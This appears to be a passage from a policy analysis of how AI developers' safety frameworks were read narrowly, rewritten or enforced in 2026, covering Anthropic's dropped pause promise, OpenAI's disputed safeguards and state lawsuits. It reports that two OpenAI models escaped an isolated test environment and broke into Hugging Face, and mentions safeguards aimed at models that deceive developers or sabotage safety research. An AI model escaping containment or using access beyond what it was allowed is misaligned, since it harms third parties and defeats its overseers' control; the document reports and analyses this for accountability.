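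By 2026, SB 53 had come into force in California, giving Google legal as well as reputational reasons to document its safety work. Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. On 30 September, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, includes a section on independent external testing. The post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed on 13 October.

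The partners therefore had the model before Google published the report. This would not make the report late under the definition in the parliamentarians' letter, under which a report is due by the time the public can use a model. It could make the report late under the Seoul text, which leaves open whether giving a model to selected outside organisations counts as deployment.

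## Safety rules read narrowly, rewritten or given legal force

Disputes over safety frameworks are harder to judge than critics' accusations that OpenAI and Google delivered too little or too late, because the company that has to follow the rules also writes, interprets and can amend them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its framework's promise to pause, and a watchdog accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its own framework required. By then, California law required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a dispute about wording could lead to a fine.

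### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage without protections that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original text defined capability levels and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

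Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, had blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, improving the rest and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) largely replaces the promise to refuse certain actions with commitments to inform the public. It has chapters on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

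Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

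In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

On a literal reading, Anthropic did not break its promise by changing it. While the old text was in force, training a model past a threshold without the required protections would have been a breach. Anthropic removed the text first, openly and with reasons, which the policy had always allowed and the Seoul commitments also allow.

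The change is harder to reconcile with the promise's purpose. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, mainly because rivals carry on. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping the promise, so the promise failed in the situation where it would have mattered most. Karnofsky answers that the policy's warning covered exactly this situation. But the company's one-sentence summary in 2025 contained no exception for competitors' behaviour, and most people who heard of the policy probably knew it from summaries like that. The revision weakened the commitment, so it is a departure, but it is not a clear breach.

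The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026. Other companies have loosened their rules too. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that four companies had weakened earlier commitments.

### What California's law added

SB 53 requires companies to set out in binding frameworks how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Companies also may not make misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity.

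*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The reasoning is that companies hold much of the expertise, and that legislators who act too early could lock in bad rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the non-profit watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that this sets a very low bar. He said a company must adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". A company can be fined for breaking a strict rule in its framework, but on Johnston's account it can remove the rule, so SB 53 gives it no reason to keep a demanding promise. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which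 the law as Johnston describes it would have allowed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

The first public test of the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI sorts its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework, whose two main levels are High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as OpenAI's first launch treated as High for cybersecurity. A model is High in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

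Under the framework, a High rating requires OpenAI to tighten its security, prevent outsiders from misusing the model and help other organisations defend themselves. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model heavily inside the company. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

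OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

| Point in dispute | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber risk | High cyber risk together with long-range autonomy |
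| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | OpenAI cannot show that it did not, since a less advanced predecessor led benchmarks for autonomous tasks | Indirect tests and internal experts found no sign of it |
| What to do about unclear wording | Clarify it before the release | Clarify it in the system card |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Even if they were, OpenAI's timing was poor, because it published its narrower reading in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule might apply. OpenAI left its text unchanged and said it meant less than critics had thought, whereas Anthropic at least changed its own text openly.

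Parts of the system card also cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim about autonomy. The company promoted the model for "long-running tasks" and credited one of the model's features with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These descriptions do not disprove the claim, since a model can work on a task for a long time without being able to run its own affairs. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

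OpenAI handled a similar uncertainty about cyberattacks more cautiously. It had no definitive evidence that the model deserved a High cyber rating, but assigned one because it could not rule out that level of ability. With autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. OpenAI can defend the difference by citing its test results. The model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, whereas OpenAI says the indirect tests for autonomy suggested that the model lacked the relevant ability.

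OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating.

### The "Critical" threshold and the promised halt

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, left an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models had worked independently for days. Johnston argued that this met even OpenAI's narrow condition for the misalignment safeguards, and asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI might argue that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" to which the safeguards apply, but that would narrow the rule even further.

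The incident also raised the more serious question of whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Several safety experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that the models appeared to have reached it.

A model can qualify as Critical in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July incident but accepted that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The models might, for instance, have needed to show that they could take deep control of a computer's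 operating system. That doubt does not affect the second test, which depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the models' strategy was new.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. That month it also proposed expanding California's legal requirements. An executive at another AI company told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

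By mid-September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Using its highest rating on a model it wanted to sell counts in OpenAI's favour, because the rating invited questions about the promised halt.

The evidence on a halt is mixed. The security restrictions that OpenAI reported in September sharply cut the chips available for some of Astra's training, which substantially slowed part of the work but did not halt it. The framework requires development to stop only until the company has specified adequate standards, so OpenAI could keep working without breaking its promise only if it had specified them before the model reached Critical. A company could also satisfy this wording with a very short pause, because it can resume once it has specified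 the standards, and it decides for itself whether they are adequate.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the promise. Nolan reported in February that OpenAI's safety commitments had become legally binding in California, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement. Between those dates, OpenAI published a second document to meet the law.

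### The missing risk tiers

That document, the Frontier Governance Framework, appeared in May 2026. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and giving each a tier from one to three, with set protections for each tier. The four risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that AI systems escape human direction.

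In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by failing to publish these assessments. Forlini reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed all three releases under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, a risk the July incident had just made prominent.

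This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it does not depend on an ambiguous condition or on how autonomous a model was. Anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, but Forlini reported that the company had committed to publishing the assessments. If so, an unpublished tier would not meet the commitment. A general reference to the older framework would also not replace a missing assessment of loss of control.

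The possible fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counted separately, for a total of twelve violations.

### The official investigations and lawsuits

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it had already signed a binding agreement with his office that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, also jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's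 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous and of misleading the public about its practices. No court has yet tested these allegations.

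The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a provision of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and the list of claims compiled by Vinyas (2026) in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, includes none under SB 53. In a passage quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, the state argues that California's laws against deceiving and harming the public are not new, even if OpenAI's technology may be.

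OpenAI's public assurances are still central to the case. The state says the company repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Deception may be easier to prove than a breach of SB 53, because a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's description of its safeguards misled people, not what an ambiguous threshold in a safety framework meant.

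The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

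California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The other remedies may matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is asking for a court order to stop the practices. Such an order could bind OpenAI in a way its own framework does not, because the company could not rewrite the order.

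Several other states have sued OpenAI, mostly alleging that it harmed or deceived ChatGPT users. In November, four advocacy organisations including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing the harms the companies themselves have warned about.

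The Federal Trade Commission has also begun to investigate. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Like Bonta, the commission is using a general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which does not depend on any AI law.
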